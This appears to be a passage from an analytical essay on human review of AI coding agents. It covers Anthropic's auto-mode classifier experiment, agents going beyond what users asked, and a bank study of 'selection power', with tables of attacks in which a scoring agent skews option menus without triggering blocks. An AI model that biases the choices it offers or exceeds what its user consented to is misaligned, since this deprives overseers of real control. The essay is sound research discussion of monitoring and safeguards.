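An experiment can show whether reviewers exercise judgement in a way that approval rates can't, because the researchers know which request is dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes one with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with an obviously dangerous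 command and recorded the tester's response. ITmedia explains that only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did no damage.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Anthropic compared them with *auto mode*, in which a second AI model (the classifier) reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked the command in 937 of the 1,053 cases, or 89 per cent.

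| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The bottom-left and top-right figures come from Anthropic's direct comparison, and the other two follow by subtraction. The classifier alone stopped 937 commands. If either the testers or the classifier could have blocked a command, the total would have been 943, so the human check would have added only six.

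Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed level. This fits Anthropic's view that as users see more approvals, they pay less attention to each one. If Anthropic didn't randomise when the command appeared, though, some of the decline could reflect differences between the testers who saw it early and those who saw it late.

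The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, and the company that ran the study sells the product that scored best. The result also measures only missed dangers, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100 per cent. A full comparison also needs the rate of needless refusals. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by its employees, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless ones.

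The testers' behaviour fits *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, but it also fits boredom. A study could separate the two by telling half of the testers that the commands came from a human colleague. In this study, every participant had the same experience, according to the passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

Evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment. Anthropic reexamined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, and had a model score the harm in each from 0 to 10. A score of 7 corresponds to deleting rows from a company's live database. ITmedia reports that 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval involved harm scored 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of flagged sessions with auto mode. Users chose their own mode,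 so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### What the classifier can take over

In March, auto mode's classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. It usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and Help Net Security reports that in August the company still advised users to review high-risk changes themselves. Willison, who accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, notes that it would still have let 11 per cent of the planted commands through.

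A more basic limit is that the classifier checks only for danger and consent. The delivery car's options A, B and C all obey the rules, so it would allow any of them. The earlier reliability threshold for review concerns choosing the better of two acceptable options, so we can't use the testers' 13.6 per cent there. Someone who clicks through a hundred harmless commands might still think hard about whether their parcels should arrive sooner if that made the delivery less safe. The experiment is a good argument for removing routine safety checks from people's screens, which would leave them more time for choices that depend on their preferences.

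### Who decides what is on the menu

Even an attentive reviewer can choose only from the options they see. Suppose the delivery car leaves out C and lets its owner choose between A and B. Both obey the rules, and neither dominates the other. If owners' weights on safety are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 57 per cent of them choose A, compared with half when all three are offered. Average utility falls from 7.25 to 6.14. A car acting alone achieves 5.5, so leaving out C removes nearly two thirds of the benefit of consulting the owner.

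De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), who work at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Grupo Santander, study this influence in *Towards Selection as Power*. They define *selection power* as an agent's ability to decide which options exist, which ones a person sees and how the agent describes them. Their term *cosmetic alignment* describes a system that passes every check, keeps full logs and explains itself, yet steers people away from the results its principal intended.

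Their remedy is to let the agent think freely but take the selection out of its hands. The process has four stages:

1. A fixed program with no goals of its own draws up a deliberately long list of candidates. The agent can't add to it or remove anything.
2. The agent scores each candidate on several objectives and writes reasons.
3. A second fixed program eliminates candidates that break a rule, limits how widely the scores can vary, and keeps the Pareto front. It then caps the number of options from each category, removes those below a minimum score on any objective, and draws the final menu by weighted lottery.
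4. A third program checks the presentation. Each option needs at least one reason for it and one against, along with required disclosures such as its risks. The program shuffles the order and blocks any menu that fails.

The random number for the lottery comes from outside the system. A program locks it in before the agent assigns any scores and reveals it only when the lottery runs. The agent therefore can't adjust its scores to suit the draw, and nobody can change the number after seeing the scores.

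The second stage is still vulnerable because the agent supplies the scores that determine the Pareto front. If the delivery car reported C's time score as 4.9 instead of 9, B would appear to dominate C, and the fixed program would delete C.

### How the limits held up

The tests bear this out. The bank's researchers simulated fraud detection, the monitoring of payment systems, and quarterly business reviews, with five tasks in each. They tried five ways of biasing the menu, and counted an attack as successful if it changed what the system presented without triggering a block. These averages include versions of the system with one or more safeguards weakened:

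| Attack by the scoring agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Exaggerate the favoured option's scores | 83.3% |
| Put every score just above the minimum | 74.8% |
| Vary the scores to probe the lottery | 34.4% |
| Give more reasons for the favoured option | 30.0% |
| Try to influence the order of the options | 0% |

With every safeguard switched on, 45.3 per cent of attacks still succeeded. Removing the caps on categories raised this to 57.3 per cent, and removing the check on presentation raised it to 48.0 per cent. There were few runs of each combination and no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The safeguards could also be too strict. When the researchers added the model's version number to the required disclosures, the system blocked every menu.

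They conclude that the design limits selection power compared with an ordinary system that ranks options by a single score, but they report no results for such a system. They also claim that no agent could guarantee its favourite a place on the menu. Their measure of concentration is hard to interpret here. It is the share of runs in which the most frequent option appears, minus one divided by the number of options on the menu. A delivery car that always showed A, B and C would score 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, despite leaving nothing out. The full system scored 0.81, so the most frequent option appeared in more than four fifths of runs, but some options may appear that often because they are good.

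The researchers didn't test the agent's ability to leave out options, since the fixed program draws up the list. This gives whoever writes the program the power to leave options out. It also requires options prepared in advance, as the bank's researchers had. A coding agent that offers a choice between approaches has usually thought of them itself, and no outside program can detect what it left out. A second agent could propose alternatives independently, or the user could be allowed to ask for more at any time.

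No people took part in these tests, so we can't tell from them whether balanced reasons or a shuffled order changes what people choose. Some related evidence comes from an automated reviewer, Anthropic's classifier. It sees what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do, but Anthropic hides the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. When Anthropic's engineers included the explanations and the results of earlier actions, the classifier did worse on the cases where agents had gone too far. A person reading the same confident explanations might be misled too.

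### Making review informative

These findings suggest four changes to how an agent consults people. None has been fully tested with human reviewers choosing among acceptable options.

| Change | What researchers have tested | What they have yet to test |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer questions | Testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on | Whether people choose better when they get fewer requests |
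| Visible trade-offs | Software that blocks one-sided descriptions | Whether people choose differently when they see both sides |
| Unranked or shuffled options | Software that defeats an attack on the order | How much the order affects people's choices |
| Measured reviewer accuracy | One planted command for each tester | Regular checks on reviewers at work |

The first change is already in use. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode by default. Users therefore see far fewer approval requests, and future approval rates won't be comparable with the 93 and 97 per cent figures. The rule in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* could reduce the number of requests further by eliminating questions whose answers make no difference.

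The delivery car could tell its owner that choosing A over C gains seven points on safety margin and loses seven points on time. If it only asked for permission to take A, the owner would have nothing to compare A with. The 39 per cent rejection rate for plans is encouraging, but a proper test would randomly assign people to see either the comparison or the bare request.

Shuffling the options is an easy way to counter the influence of their order, and it also lets designers measure that influence. If owners choose the top route more often than chance would predict, the order is affecting their choices. A recommendation from the agent would probably influence them more than the order does, so the car could withhold its recommendation until the owner has chosen.

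Measuring accuracy is harder when every option is acceptable, because no answer is wrong. The car could occasionally add D to the menu, provided that owners know such checks happen and the car never carries out D. B is better than D on both safety and time, so an owner who cares about those two things and compares the scores should not choose D. An owner who clicks at random on a menu of four has about a 6 per cent chance of avoiding D ten times in a row.
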